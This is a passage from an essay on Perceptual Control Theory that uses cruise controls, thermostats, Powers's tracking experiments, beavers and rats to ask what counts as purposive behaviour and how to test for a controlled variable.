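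Anyone who mistakes the reference for a stimulus will see a device that reacts to outside input, and will find no place in the diagram for a purpose. Powers found a related mistake in studies of pilots and gunners. In a typical experiment, a person moves a control to keep a pointer on a mark, and the researcher calls the gap between pointer and mark "the error". But the gap is only something the person sees. The error is the difference between what the person sees and what they intend to see, which the researcher can't read off the dial. For example, a helmsman who knows that his compass reads wrong may deliberately hold it several degrees off the ordered course. He sees the gap he intends to see, so there is no error.

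### How much a control system lets through

Powers derived the behaviour of such systems from two equations. He assumed very little about the inside of the system, only that a quantity it senses, $q_i$, determines a quantity it produces, $q_o$. In a cruise control, $q_i$ is the speed of the car and $q_o$ is how far the throttle is open. The system equation is

$$q_o = f(q_i).$$

The speed depends in turn on the throttle and on everything else that affects it, such as hills and wind. Powers gathered all of this into a disturbing quantity, $q_d$. The environment equation is

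$$q_i = g(q_o) + h(q_d).$$

The term $h(q_d)$ is what the disturbance would do to the speed if the throttle stayed where it was. Let $q_i^*$ and $q_o^*$ be the speed and the throttle opening on a level road in still air, where $h(q_d)$ is zero. Two ratios now describe the loop. $U$ is how much the throttle changes for each unit of change in speed, and $V$ is how much the speed changes for each unit of change in the throttle. ($U$ and $V$ need not be constants, since Powers obtained them by expanding $f$ and $g$ around the undisturbed values.) In these terms the equations become

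$$q_o - q_o^* = U(q_i - q_i^*)$$

$$q_i - q_i^* = V(q_o - q_o^*) + h(q_d).$$

Putting the first into the second gives $q_i - q_i^* = UV(q_i - q_i^*) + h(q_d)$, and collecting terms gives

$$q_i - q_i^* = \frac{h(q_d)}{1 - UV}.$$

The product $UV$ is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a change in speed feeds back through the throttle to produce a further change in speed. The gain is negative when the system opposes changes in speed.

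Suppose a cruise control opens the throttle by 15 percentage points for each mile per hour the car loses, and each point adds 2 miles per hour. Then $U$ is −15, $V$ is 2 and the loop gain is −30, the lowest value Powers typically estimated for the people in his experiments. A hill that would cut the speed by 10 miles per hour if the throttle stayed fixed cuts it by only 10/31, or about 0.3. That drop opens the throttle by nearly 5 points, which restores the other 9.7 miles per hour.

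A car with a jammed throttle has a $U$ of zero, because its speed has no effect on the throttle. The loop gain is therefore also zero, and the car loses the whole 10 miles per hour. If the throttle were connected backwards, so that a loss of speed closed it slightly, a loop gain of +0.5 would double the loss to 20 miles per hour. At +1 or more, the formula no longer applies, because the speed runs away or oscillates.

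If the designer doubles the control system's sensitivity, so that the loop gain is −60, the error falls by about half, but the throttle's contribution rises only from 9.7 miles per hour to 9.8. The hill requires nearly the same throttle however sensitive the system is.

The two equations do not include a reference signal. Powers pointed out that he had assumed no model of what is inside the system, so the derivation shows that a system with a large negative loop gain will hold its input steady, but not that the system contains a signal specifying the value. The closest thing to a purpose in the mathematics is an adjustable constant in the function $f$. Changing it can make the system hold its input at 55 instead of 65. In an old thermostat, this constant is the position of a screw. PCT's definition seems safest if "signal" means whatever part of the system sets the value at which it holds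 its input, including cases like the screw.

The defended value is also only an estimate of the reference. A crude version of the same cruise control might close the throttle completely when there is no error. The car would then need some error to keep moving, and with a reference of 65 miles per hour it would settle at about 62.9 on a level road. An observer who inferred the car's purpose from its speed would be wrong by about two miles per hour. This gap shrinks as the loop gain grows, so it hardly matters in good control systems, and better designs remove it by making the throttle respond to accumulated error.

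Since cause and effect run in a circle here, someone might ask why the thermostat controls the room and the room doesn't control the thermostat. In a note of 1988, Powers treated the two sides of a loop alike and gave each an input of its own. One side multiplies what it receives by $K$ and the other by $E$. With $r$ for the reference on the first side and $d$ for the disturbance on the second, the quantity that the second side passes back comes out as

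$$p = \frac{KE}{1 - KE}\left(r + \frac{d}{K}\right).$$

If $K$ is large and $E$ is about 1, then $p$ follows $r$ almost exactly, and only a small fraction of $d$ reaches $p$. The sign of $p$ is reversed because his simplified diagram adds where a comparator would subtract. The side of the loop that amplifies determines $p$. In a heated room, that side is the thermostat, because a tiny movement of its switch releases the heat of a boiler, while the room itself does not amplify.

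The same point rules out the compass needle, which Rosenblueth and Wiener counted as purposive in 1950. The needle swings back using only the energy that a push put into it, whereas a control system draws on a separate supply and so can oppose a push with far more energy than the error contains.

### Goals that do not exist

PCT can explain why a woman searches her flat for keys that have fallen down a drain. Her purpose is a reference signal that specifies a perception, roughly that of having the keys in her hand. This signal exists while she searches. Because her hand is empty, what she perceives differs from what the signal specifies, and the difference keeps her searching. The explanation doesn't require the keys to be in the flat, or even to exist. Similarly, a torpedo circling in an empty sea has a goal because its reference signal exists even when there is no target.

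Like Powers, Bourbon (1992), in *Foreword to Living Control Systems II*, blamed the scientific rejection of purpose on the worry about backward causation. Von Glasersfeld had already answered that worry with his example of a jogger. PCT adds to that answer something physical that an engineer can identify, such as a voltage or the position of a screw, and that anyone can change to see whether the behaviour changes with it.

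One problem with defining a purpose as a perception to be achieved is that anything that produces the right perception fulfils the purpose. If a friend left a perfect copy of the woman's keys on the table, her search would end, with no error left to correct. A PCT theorist can reply that she also controls other perceptions, and that an error will appear when the copy fails to turn in the lock. Yet she wanted her keys all along, not a series of perceptions that matched them. The definition fits a cruise control without this problem. If its speedometer reads 65 when the car is doing 60, the driver has reason to complain, but there is no reason to think the machine's purpose was anything more than the reading.

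### Throws

Rosenblueth and colleagues allowed that a snake's strike might be purposive without feedback. PCT has more difficulty allowing this, because a reference signal takes effect through comparison with what the system senses. A darts player cannot steer a dart after she releases it. In the terms of the 1978 paper, the function $g$ is missing for the rest of the flight, the loop gain is zero, and the throw and the draughts in the room determine the dart's path.

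Powers thought that organisms are practically never in this position, because their actions always affect what they sense. This is true of the player's arm. Her nervous system senses the strain in each tendon and corrects it within about 20 milliseconds, by Powers's estimate, so feedback controls her arm movement throughout the throw. But she wanted to hit the bull's-eye, not to have a certain feeling in her arm.

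Feedback can also arrive late. A player who sees her first two darts drift to the left will aim the third further to the right, and over an evening she controls where her darts land. Powers analysed loops of this kind, in which action and result take turns, and found that they behave like continuous ones as long as the system does not make its whole computed correction at once. If the cruise control with a loop gain of −30 did so, it would respond to a loss of 10 miles per hour with enough throttle to add 300, then respond to that with an even larger cut, and its error would grow about thirtyfold at each turn. If it moves the throttle only 1/31 of the way to the computed setting at each turn, it settles immediately at the same 0.3 miles per hour below its target.

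A man on a quay has one chance to throw a rope to a boat that is drifting away. He throws harder because the boat is far off, and aims to one side because of the wind. He has chosen an outcome in advance and fitted his means to it, so it would be strange to deny that he has a purpose just because he cannot steer the rope in the air. The 1993 description of purpose, as the selection of an outcome before it occurs, fits this case well enough. He has a reference (the rope in the boat) that differs from what he sees (the rope in his hand). But he cannot control where the rope lands once he has thrown it, so a sudden gust will make him miss. For people, then, having a purpose does not require feedback from the result, although reliably achieving it usually does.

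I would not extend this concession to simple machines, because they have nothing it could apply to. One example is a heating system that senses only the outdoor temperature and runs the boiler by a formula that an engineer worked out to give 20 °C inside. On cold nights it runs the boiler for longer, and the room stays at about 20 °C. If a dozen guests arrive and the room reaches 25 °C, the boiler carries on as before. The purpose of keeping the room at 20 °C belongs entirely to the engineer. The man on the quay would recognise a miss when he saw one, but no part of this heating system registers the room's temperature, so no state of it could count as a failure to reach 20 °C.

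### Plans and predictions

People also act on errors that have not happened yet. A driver who sees a hill ahead may press the accelerator before the car slows down, whereas a cruise control responds only after the car has lost a little speed. Powers accepted that sensing a disturbance in advance might sometimes help, but he denied that it could replace feedback. Computing the right action beforehand would require knowing every disturbance that was going to act, the exact effect of the action on the result, and the laws of physics that connect them. Small inaccuracies in a muscle's force also grow quickly, because force changes acceleration, which builds up into speed and then position. In the hill example, with a loop gain of −30, foresight could prevent a speed loss of only 0.3 miles per hour.

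He gave the Federal Reserve's use of interest rates to regulate the economy as an example of computed action that fails. This is an odd example because a central bank watches what happens to prices and then adjusts its rates again, which is feedback with a long delay.

Active inference, a more recent theory of behaviour, relies much more on prediction than PCT does. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) describe an agent as having a model of how each available action would change the world. The agent scores the possible futures and uses the scores to pick its next action. It uses what it senses only to correct its beliefs about the world. Its goals are a probability distribution over the states it prefers, whereas PCT uses a single reference value. A body that prefers to be at about 37 °C would be "surprised", in the theory's special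 sense, to be at 35 °C, and would act to avoid this.

PCT and active inference are closer on what a goal is than on how it leads to action. *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (2022) observes that a control theorist would call such fixed preferences reference states. In both theories, a goal is a present state of the system that specifies what the system should sense, and it can exist when its object does not. A distribution can express more than a single value, for example that 36.5 °C is nearly as good as 37 °C but 35 °C is much worse. In PCT the error drives action directly, while in active inference a model of the world comes between the two.

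Powers's argument against computed action works against a system that calculates once and then acts without checking the result, but not against an agent that predicts, acts, observes the result and predicts again, because that agent is still in a feedback loop. His derivation also assumes that the loop settles quickly enough for delays not to matter. Heating a cold house takes hours. If a thermostat's reference jumps from 16 °C to 20 °C at seven in the morning, the family will be cold at breakfast, however high the loop gain, because the boiler's heat output is limited. A thermostat with a record of how fast the house warms up can start the boiler at five. It still needs a sensor in the room, since a window may have been open all night.

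## How to test whether a system has a purpose

An observer usually cannot read the reference signal of an animal or a machine. But a control system counteracts changes to the variable it controls and lets other variables drift, so an experimenter can find the controlled variable by disturbing things. PCT's procedure for doing this, the test for the controlled variable, has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls. It has to be something the system could sense.
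2. Choose a disturbance and work out how far it would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, look for whatever cancelled the disturbance.
4. Stop the system from sensing the variable. If the system was controlling it, the same disturbance should now have its full effect.

In *Perceptual Control Theory*, Powers, Abbott and colleagues illustrate the test with beavers. A wild guess might be that a beaver builds its dam to quieten the water. In a 1983 study they cite, researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker near some beavers, and the beavers piled mud on it. This is good evidence that beavers control noise, because burying a loudspeaker doesn't deepen the pond, but it doesn't show that they control only noise. If a beaver also repaired a silent leak,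 it would have to be controlling something else. Step 4 would require blocking the beavers' hearing.

Most psychology experiments look for an effect of what the researcher manipulates, whereas this test counts an effect as evidence against the hypothesis and the absence of one as evidence for it. That makes the prediction in step 2 essential. Painting a thermostat blue doesn't change the temperature of the room, but this isn't evidence of control, because nobody would expect paint to change the temperature anyway. The test can also miss a real purpose. On a night so cold that the boiler never stops, any further drop in the outdoor temperature cools the room, just as it would if nothing were controlling the temperature.

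### Six experiments with a stick and a screen

Powers demonstrated the method in 1978 with six experiments using the same equipment. A practised subject sat at a screen holding a stick that pivoted near the elbow. A short bar of light, the cursor, moved up and down over a fixed grid of dots. Sixty times a second, a computer set the cursor's position by adding a slowly changing random number to the stick's position. That number was the disturbance, and the subject could detect it only through its effect on the cursor. A critic had suggested that Powers's earlier subjects were memorising the regular waves he used as disturbances, so he switched to a random sequence that would repeat only after 37,000 hours.

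Each run began with the disturbance at zero. Powers took the position where the subject was holding the cursor as the reference value, then started the disturbance, which typically lasted 60 seconds.

In the first experiment, he asked subjects to keep the cursor level with the middle row of dots. It strayed by about 2% of the full scale (as a root mean square, an average that gives large errors more weight). The stick's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second, he asked them to hold the cursor at another position of their choice, and they did so equally well. The apparatus therefore did not determine the position they maintained.

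In the online tracking task *Nature of Control*, a person can choose to keep the cursor about 100 pixels from the target. The error score is then large, but a separate stability score is also large, which shows that the person is controlling the cursor well.

In the third experiment, the subjects moved the cursor up and down in a slow rhythm. Before the disturbance began, the stick and the cursor moved alike, so an onlooker would have said the subject was moving the stick rhythmically. After the disturbance began, the cursor kept its rhythm but the stick moved irregularly. Powers judged the rhythm by eye, which he considered good enough for a demonstration but not for serious work.

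In the fourth experiment he changed the link between stick and cursor, so that the same stick movement had up to three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. The cursor still strayed by only about 2%, and most subjects noticed nothing. In a harder version, he reversed the link near the centre, and a few subjects complained that the handle was broken. They learned to skip quickly across the reversed region and did as well as everyone else.

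A researcher who had plotted the stick's position against the disturbance in this experiment would have found a neat curve, and might have taken it for a law of the human nervous system. But the curve's shape came from the link that Powers had programmed. He called this mistake the behavioural illusion. His other example is a bird that cannot move its eyes, so it turns its head to follow a bug. The head's movement matches the bug's exactly because of the geometry of vision, and would still match it if the bird's nerves changed greatly. Someone testing for a purpose therefore learns more from what stays the same than from how the system responds.

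The fifth experiment put four cursors side by side, each with its own random disturbance. Pushing the stick one way moved two of them up and the other two down. The subject picked one cursor and held it steady, and Powers calculated a stability factor for each. The formula, as it appears in Powers's collected papers, is

$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{exp}}}{V_{\text{obs}}}}.$$

$V_{\text{obs}}$ is the variance of the cursor's position, a measure of how widely it spreads. $V_{\text{exp}}$ is the variance it would have if the stick and the disturbance moved independently. Powers calculated $V_{\text{exp}}$ by adding their separate contributions. If the stick does nothing to steady the cursor, the two variances are equal and $S$ is zero. If the stick cancels the disturbance, $S$ is negative.

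For controlled cursors, $S$ was typically between −4 and −9, so their variance was between 1/25 and 1/100 of what independent movements would have produced. For the other cursors, $S$ was between −1 and +1 on short runs and close to zero over ten minutes. Powers then carried out step 4 by covering cursors with a strip of cardboard. The subject lost control of the chosen cursor when Powers covered it, but covering any of the others made no difference.

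In the last experiment, Powers asked subjects to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of one cursor. Most were baffled at first, and some needed broad hints. They could, for example, keep the first and fourth cursors level while both moved up and down the screen, or keep three cursors in a straight line or at a fixed angle. Powers counted 16 aspects that a person could control, although only one at a time, because there was only one stick.

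Every movement of the stick affected all 16 aspects, so nobody could have inferred the subject's purpose from the movements. The stability factor singles out one aspect from the 16 without anyone having to ask the subject. This answers much of Taylor's complaint that an observer can single out one result of a torpedo's run as its goal only by tacitly bringing in human purposes. However, the test works only for results that the experimenter has thought of measuring, so a subject controlling a seventeenth aspect would have seemed to be controlling nothing.

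In these experiments, the stick's position correlated with the disturbance at better than .99, although the subject couldn't see the disturbance. The stick's position normally correlated with the controlled cursor at less than .1, although the cursor was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance. A standard analysis would have discarded the cursor as irrelevant to the behaviour. The correlation with the cursor is low because the subject controls it successfully, cancelling nearly everything that would move it. The little movement left over is almost unrelated to the stick's position.

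Powers described the six experiments only in general terms and did not report how many people took part. He presented them as demonstrations, like those in an introductory physics course, and hoped that others would repeat them.

### Later evidence, and how far it reaches

Others did repeat them. The psychologist Richard Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, traces his interest in purpose to the 1978 paper, and like Powers he treats purposive behaviour and control as the same thing. In a simple demonstration he suggests, you ask a friend to keep a fingertip level with yours while you move your finger about. Two descriptions fit what an onlooker sees: your finger is causing the friend's movements, or the friend is trying to stay level. The test for the controlled variable can help to decide between them. You hold your finger still and gently push the friend's hand aside. If the hand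 comes back, your finger's movement can't be the cause, because your finger hasn't moved.

Researchers have also compared people with computer models of a control system. In a one-minute run reported by Powers and colleagues, a person followed a moving target with a mouse, with an average error of 10% of the target's range. A model fitted to the run differed from the person's mouse movements by only 3.6%. Since that is less than half of the tracking error, the model must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. The fit required a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and without it the difference rose to 6%. This counts against an old objection that feedback is too slow to guide behaviour.

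A good fit to one run is weak evidence by itself, because a flexible model can fit many kinds of data. *Models and their worlds* describes a better strategy, which is to match the model to a single person under one condition and then change the conditions so that the theory has to predict something new. Using a single person matters because an average over many people could look like smooth control even if no individual behaved that way.

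*A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) reviewed the 13 tracking studies that had used PCT models, with 53 participants in all. It found evidence that people act against disturbances to keep what they see at reference values, which they set themselves and which differ from person to person. It also called for comparisons with rival models and studies of how people learn movements. Fifty-three participants is a small number after four decades, although each supplied many measurements.

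Perceptual control theory needs to be compared with its rivals because some tracking results seem to favour them. People lag behind a target that moves unpredictably, but not behind one that repeats a regular wave. Many researchers have inferred that the nervous system builds a model of the world and predicts where the target will be. Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, propose the simpler explanation that a moving target's speed shifts where people see it. Someone who controlled this shifted perception would keep up without a model of the world. On either explanation the person is trying to stay on the target, so the dispute is over how people do this, not whether they have a purpose.

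All of this concerns people moving a stick or a mouse to keep something in place, usually because an experimenter has asked them to. Powers and colleagues think the result extends to all behaviour, and point out that eating breakfast and brushing teeth also involve controlled variables, references and disturbances. But describing breakfast in these terms doesn't test whether it involves control. Their opening example of a purpose is someone determined to marry despite disapproving parents and competing suitors, and an experimenter could not control when suitors appear. In 1978 Powers himself had warned against assuming that every example of behaviour involves control.

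Better support comes from tests outside tracking. The beavers are one case, and hungry rats are another. Suppose that a rat gets one pellet of food for every $n$ presses of a lever, and that an experimenter also drops free pellets into its dish at a rate $q_d$. If the rat controls its food intake at a rate $q_i^*$, then according to Powers its rate of pressing should be

$$q_o = n(q_i^* - q_d).$$

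The rat should therefore press faster when each pellet requires more presses, slow down when free food arrives, and stop when the free food alone is enough. Powers cited earlier experiments that agreed with this. Powers and colleagues also cite a 1986 study in which rats that got all their food by pressing a lever kept their intake at 20 to 25 grams a day while the number of presses required per gram rose from 20 to 1,000. That intake took some 400 to 500 presses a day at first and at least 20,000 at the highest requirement. The weight of the food is therefore a much better guide to what the rat wants than the number of presses.

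When behaviour is less constrained, the controlled variable can be hard to identify even when something is plainly under control. A fielder running to catch a fly ball is surely controlling some aspect of how the ball looks to him. That aspect might be the ball's direction, its apparent speed or the straightness of its path, and controlling one of these often steadies the others too. Researchers still disagree about which one the fielder controls. Marken recommends using computer models when experiments alone cannot separate the candidates.

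The question about machines doesn't depend much on whether everything people do is control. An experimenter can disturb a machine directly and can often cover its sensors too. The greater danger with machines is that the test will indicate a purpose where there is none.

### Thermostats, balls and running water

A thermostat easily passes this test. Suppose opening a window on a winter evening would cool a room from 20 °C to 14 °C if the boiler ran no more than before. Instead, the room stays near 20 °C and the boiler runs much longer. If someone then encloses the thermostat in a small box that keeps it at 20 °C, the room gets cold, although the boiler and its wiring still work.

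The test also rules out the heat coming from the furnace as the controlled variable, because opening the window makes that heat vary more. Engineers call the controlled variable of such a system its "output", which IAPCT (2022) points out is a misleading name for the temperature of a room.

A ball in a bowl is a harder case because it rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it up the side and lets go. Whether it passes step 3 depends on what the prediction in step 2 includes. If the experimenter allows for gravity and the slope of the bowl, a steady push moves the ball exactly as far as predicted, and the ball controls nothing. If the experimenter leaves gravity out, the ball seems to resist the push. The first three steps don't determine whether gravity belongs to the ball's surroundings or to the system under test.

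Springs make the problem worse. If a block is attached to a wall by a weak spring of stiffness $k$, a steady force $F$ moves it by $F/k$. Adding a second spring, 30 times as stiff, reduces the movement to $F/(31k)$. In the notation of the loop equations, the second spring turns a displacement of the block into an opposing force ($U = -30k$), and that force moves the block back ($V = 1/k$). The loop gain is −30, the same as the cruise control's. If the force varied slowly at random, the stability factor would be about −42, far beyond what any of his subjects typically achieved. He reckoned the odds against factors between −4 and −9 arising by chance at thousands or even billions to one, but those odds only count against chance, and a spring's resistance to the force is not due to chance.

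Step 4 excludes the spring because it has no separate sensor to cover. The spring's stretch both registers the block's movement and pulls the block back, so anyone who unhooks the spring to stop it from registering the movement also removes the force that opposed it. In a thermostat, someone can cut the sensor off from the room's temperature, or give it a false reading, and leave the boiler in working order. A ball, like the spring, has no separate sensor that could be given a false reading of its position.

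Control differs from mere equilibrium in that the variable acts on the system through a sensor, and the sensor's state, not the variable itself, governs the response. This arrangement also lets a control system amplify, because the sensor only has to switch on the energy for the response, not supply it.

A stream running downhill looks more purposive than a ball, since it flows round boulders and fills hollows until it can spill over. But the water only follows the slope beneath it at every point, and it would do the same if there were no sea. The rivers that feed the Great Salt Lake in Utah end there, more than a thousand metres above sea level, because the water evaporates as fast as it arrives. Nothing about the rivers changes to get the water any further, as we would expect if they were trying to reach the sea.

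A lake with an outlet imitates control more closely. When rain raises the level, more water flows out over the lip and the level falls again. The rivers upstream supply the water, and with it the energy, for this. A toilet tank also keeps its level, but it uses a float and a valve. If someone holds the float up after a flush, the tank stays empty even though the pipe is full and the valve works. A lake has no float, and the height of the water above the lip drives the water out directly, so nobody can make the outflow respond to a different height without changing the actual one.

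### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of science had meanwhile looked for a definition of goal-directedness rather than a test for it. In *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, Simon (1976) names R. B. Braithwaite, Ernest Nagel and Gerd Sommerhoff among those who tried to restate claims about goals in terms that don't mention goals. Their analyses relied largely on two properties, both found in James's Romeo, that philosophers came to call plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it keeps heading for that result when something pushes it off course.

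A ball in a bowl also passes this test, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the rim and returns there after a push. To exclude cases of this kind, Nagel added the condition that the variables that compensate for each other must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment does not fix the value of the other by a law of nature. The ball does not meet this condition, because its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. The thermostat does, since the boiler can be either on or off when the room is at 16 °C, as a jammed switch will show.

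This condition has nearly the same function as step 4. Without it, the philosophers' analysis is worse than the PCT test at distinguishing control from equilibrium, but the two agree on most cases when it is included. The PCT test is easier to apply because it gives the experimenter a procedure to follow and ends by identifying a particular variable.

The plasticity test works better than the PCT test for actions that can't be corrected once they have begun. A man on a quay who throws a rope to a drifting boat can't counteract a gust while the rope is in the air, so disturbing the rope will not reveal his purpose. Moving the boat before he throws will, because he will throw harder or aim elsewhere. However, the plasticity test also counts a heating system that senses only the outdoor temperature as purposive, because it reaches 20 °C by different routes on mild and cold nights. Only a disturbance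 indoors shows that the system isn't controlling the indoor temperature. Observers need both tests for people but can usually rely on the PCT test for simple machines.

### Armies and computer programs

Although Powers denied that an army is a control system, an army holding a bridge seems to pass all four steps. When the enemy pushes the defenders back, headquarters sends reinforcements until they recover the ground. If someone cuts the telephone lines, the reinforcements don't come.

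The natural way to defend Powers is to say that the reference is in the general's head. She compares the reports with what she wants and uses the army to correct the difference, much as a driver uses a car, and we would not say that the car has the purpose of staying in its lane.

Sometimes, though, no one's head contains the value that a group defends. Suppose two people share an office and each has a machine that can heat or cool. One sets hers to 22 °C and the other sets his to 18 °C. If each machine works in proportion to its own error, with the same strength $G$, their combined effect at temperature $T$ is

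$$G(22 - T) + G(18 - T) = 2G(20 - T).$$

The office stays at 20 °C and resists an open window twice as strongly as it would with one machine. An experimenter who stopped at step 3 would conclude that the purpose is to keep the office at 20 °C, but neither machine has that purpose. Covering the sensors one at a time would reveal the machines' real references. Powers and colleagues describe a similar conflict within a person, where two conflicting demands on one control system produce a "virtual" reference that satisfies neither. Similarly, if two officers disagree about where the front line should be, it may hold firm at a place neither chose.

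When a group passes the test, there is control somewhere in it, but the group itself doesn't necessarily have a purpose. Being made up of many controllers can't disqualify an army, because PCT also describes a person as many control systems, arranged in about eleven levels. Whether a group has its own purpose seems to depend on whether one thing in the loop specifies the value that the whole group defends. A standing order at headquarters comes fairly close to this if whoever is on duty compares it with the latest reports. An army with such an order has a better claim to be a control system than Powers allowed.

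Computer scientists have also devised formal tests for goals in programs. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. Powers's fourth experiment made such a change, and people adapted to it. A thermostat would not adapt. If someone rewired it so that calling for heat let in cold air, it would keep calling for heat as the room froze. A thermostat therefore passes the PCT test but fails this one, unless the system under test includes the engineer, who would have wired it differently if calling for heat had let in cold air. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no test with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is pursuing a given goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues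 measured how fully language models use their abilities when given a task, and found that most did not use them fully. These measures can handle goals that a program reaches by planning, without holding a variable steady along the way. But a score for predictive success doesn't require the system to have a sensor or a reference signal. A ball in a bowl has neither, yet its behaviour is very easy to predict by supposing that it wants to reach the bottom.

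## Goals set from outside and goals set from within

The test for the controlled variable can show that a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, but it can't show who chose that temperature. PCT authors think it matters who did. A user sets a thermostat's reference with a dial, whereas an organism's references come from within. These authors disagree about whether the thermostat still has some kind of purpose or only the user does.

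In *The Things We Do*, Cziko contrasts cruise control with the driver who uses it. The driver can raise or lower the machine's target speed with buttons marked "accelerate" and "coast", but nobody can set the driver's own goals this way. A passenger who wants him to slow down has to ask. The driver hears the request and may slow down, ignore it, or speed up to annoy the passenger. Short of overwhelming force, nobody can guarantee that a taxi driver will slow down or that a teenager will be home by midnight.

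The neuroscientist Henry Yin similarly holds, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* (2013), that people can influence an animal's reference signals only indirectly, for example by depriving it of something essential. But he concedes that they could do it directly, by manipulating its nervous system, if they understood how its comparators worked. If a surgeon could fit a dial to a rat's hunger, the rat would presumably still look for food, and would eat as much as the dial was set to. So the absence of dials on animals may only reflect what people know how to build. To distinguish animals from machines more firmly, PCT theorists have to explain where an animal's references come from.

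### How one control system sets another's reference

PCT holds that most references in an organism are the outputs of other control systems. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) quotes Powers's 1973 summary of the whole hierarchy: "control by means of adjusting reference signals for lower-order systems."

In a later paper, Powers illustrates this with a driver who reaches up to adjust his rear-view mirror. Three low-level systems could control the position of his hand, one for each dimension of space. A higher-level system senses the hand's position relative to the mirror, compares it with the intended one, and converts the error into new references for the three systems below. It cannot control any muscle directly. It also never senses the weight of the arm, because the lower systems have already cancelled its effect.

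The higher system can move the hand only by changing the reference that specifies what the lower system is to sense. If it sent commands straight to the muscles, Yin points out, the hand would move away from the position the reference still specified, and the lower system would pull it back.

*The Things We Do* describes a two-person demonstration that partly illustrates this. One person holds her arm straight out in front of her. The other rests a hand lightly on hers and tells her to drop her arm to her side as soon as she feels a downward push. When the second person pushes, the first resists for a fraction of a second, even though she means to move her arm in that direction. On the PCT account, the system that holds her arm up reacts to the push before the slower system above it can change the reference. But any theory that combines fast reflexes with slower decisions would predict the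 same resistance. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that control has layers, but weaker evidence that the upper layer works by setting references.

Fever shows a reference changing more directly. Early in a fever, someone whose temperature is already above normal feels cold, shivers and fetches a blanket because her body's reference temperature has risen. The higher body temperature helps her immune system. When the fever breaks, the reference drops back and she sweats until her temperature falls to match it. When Cziko wrote, physiologists had not fully worked out how the body changes the reference. A germ from outside provokes the fever, but it doesn't supply the new value as a person does when setting a thermostat.

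The hierarchy also offers a way to explain why someone does something. In Cziko's example, Mr Smith walks to the corner shop to buy a newspaper. He wants the newspaper to check share prices, because he is trying to build up his savings so that he can retire at sixty. Each reason names a reference one level higher, but eventually the reasons run out. Powers accepted that the references at the highest level cannot come from a higher one. He chose "essentially to ignore" the question of where they do come from, though he suggested that they might be built in or come from memory. He had been more definite in 1973, when he stated in *Science* that the highest-order references are inherited.

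So the hierarchy explains how Mr Smith's goal of buying a newspaper comes from within him, but not how the goals at the top do. A distinction between organisms and machines based on who sets the goal depends on where those top goals come from.

### Inherited references and trial and error

According to PCT, organisms have intrinsic reference signals, which are inherited rather than learned. These specify values for what Yin, following the cybernetician Ross Ashby, calls essential variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, which an animal must control to survive. Blood pressure is a well-understood example. Receptors in the arteries of the neck sense the pressure, and the built-in firing rate of certain brainstem neurons serves as the reference. The difference between the two can change the heart rate.

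A newborn baby already has such control systems, but they can do very little. It sweats when it is too hot but cannot walk out of a burning room. It will have to acquire other control systems, and Powers, in *Living Control Systems II*, saw a puzzle in how it could do so. An organism that can neither sense nor control a variable has no means of working out how to change its behaviour to control it, while one that does have the means already has most of the control system it is supposed to be acquiring.

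He proposed that organisms get out of this difficulty by random change, which he called reorganisation. When an intrinsic variable departs from its reference, the error causes random changes in the settings and connections of the other control systems for as long as it lasts. When a change reduces the error, reorganisation slows down and the organism keeps the new arrangement.

Yin describes how this might work for someone who burns a hand. A signal regularly comes just before the heat but at first barely affects the nerves that withdraw the hand. The pain starts random changes, one of which may strengthen the connection between the signal and those nerves. Next time the hand withdraws sooner and the burn is milder, so the changes slow down and the stronger connection survives. Yin adds that this account is too simple for the sight, smell or crackle of a fire, because such signals usually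 have no direct route to the nerves in the spinal cord. He suggests that a higher-level system may instead come to change the reference of the withdrawal reflex.

A thermostat could have a crude version of this. Suppose someone has wired a thermostat backwards, so that calling for heat lets in cold air, and an engineer adds a box that reconnects the wires at random whenever the room has been below 10 °C for an hour. After a few attempts, the box would find the right wiring and stop changing it, without any information about what had been wrong. The 10 °C limit serves as an intrinsic reference, but the engineer chose it.

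*Reorg evolution* (2022) presents reorganisation as a form of trial and error that can be modelled, and concedes that the theory of learning lagged behind the rest of PCT. It also calls the concept irrefutable, which is a weakness in a scientific theory. But the only irrefutable part is that a system which keeps changing until its errors disappear will have small errors once it stops changing. Experiments are needed to determine whether animals learn this way.

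Blind change may also be too slow. A system with 20 connections, each either on or off, has about a million possible arrangements, and if only one worked, finding it could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. The search is feasible only if partial successes count, as they do when withdrawing slightly earlier makes a burn slightly milder. Powers suspected that awareness also helps by directing reorganisation to the part of the hierarchy that needs it. He based this on therapists' common observation that patients make progress once they become aware of what their problem really is.

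Reorganisation means that nobody writes a learned goal into an animal from outside. The animal's own errors drive the changes, and its inherited standards determine which ones last. In the *Science* paper, Powers concluded that behaviour is self-determined in a significant sense and doubted that people would ever succeed in conditioning one another. This goes too far, because somebody who controls a hungry dog's food also controls which changes in the dog will end its hunger. A trainer can't set the dog's references directly, but she can strongly influence which ones it ends up with.

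### A broad and a narrow reading of "purpose"

Suppose, then, that PCT is right about organisms. What does this imply about the thermostat? On a broad reading of "purpose", the source of the reference makes no difference. The reading rests on an argument with two premises:

1. A system has a purpose if something in it specifies a value for what it senses, and it acts to keep what it senses near that value.
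2. Every control system does this, whoever chose the value.
3. Therefore every control system has a purpose.

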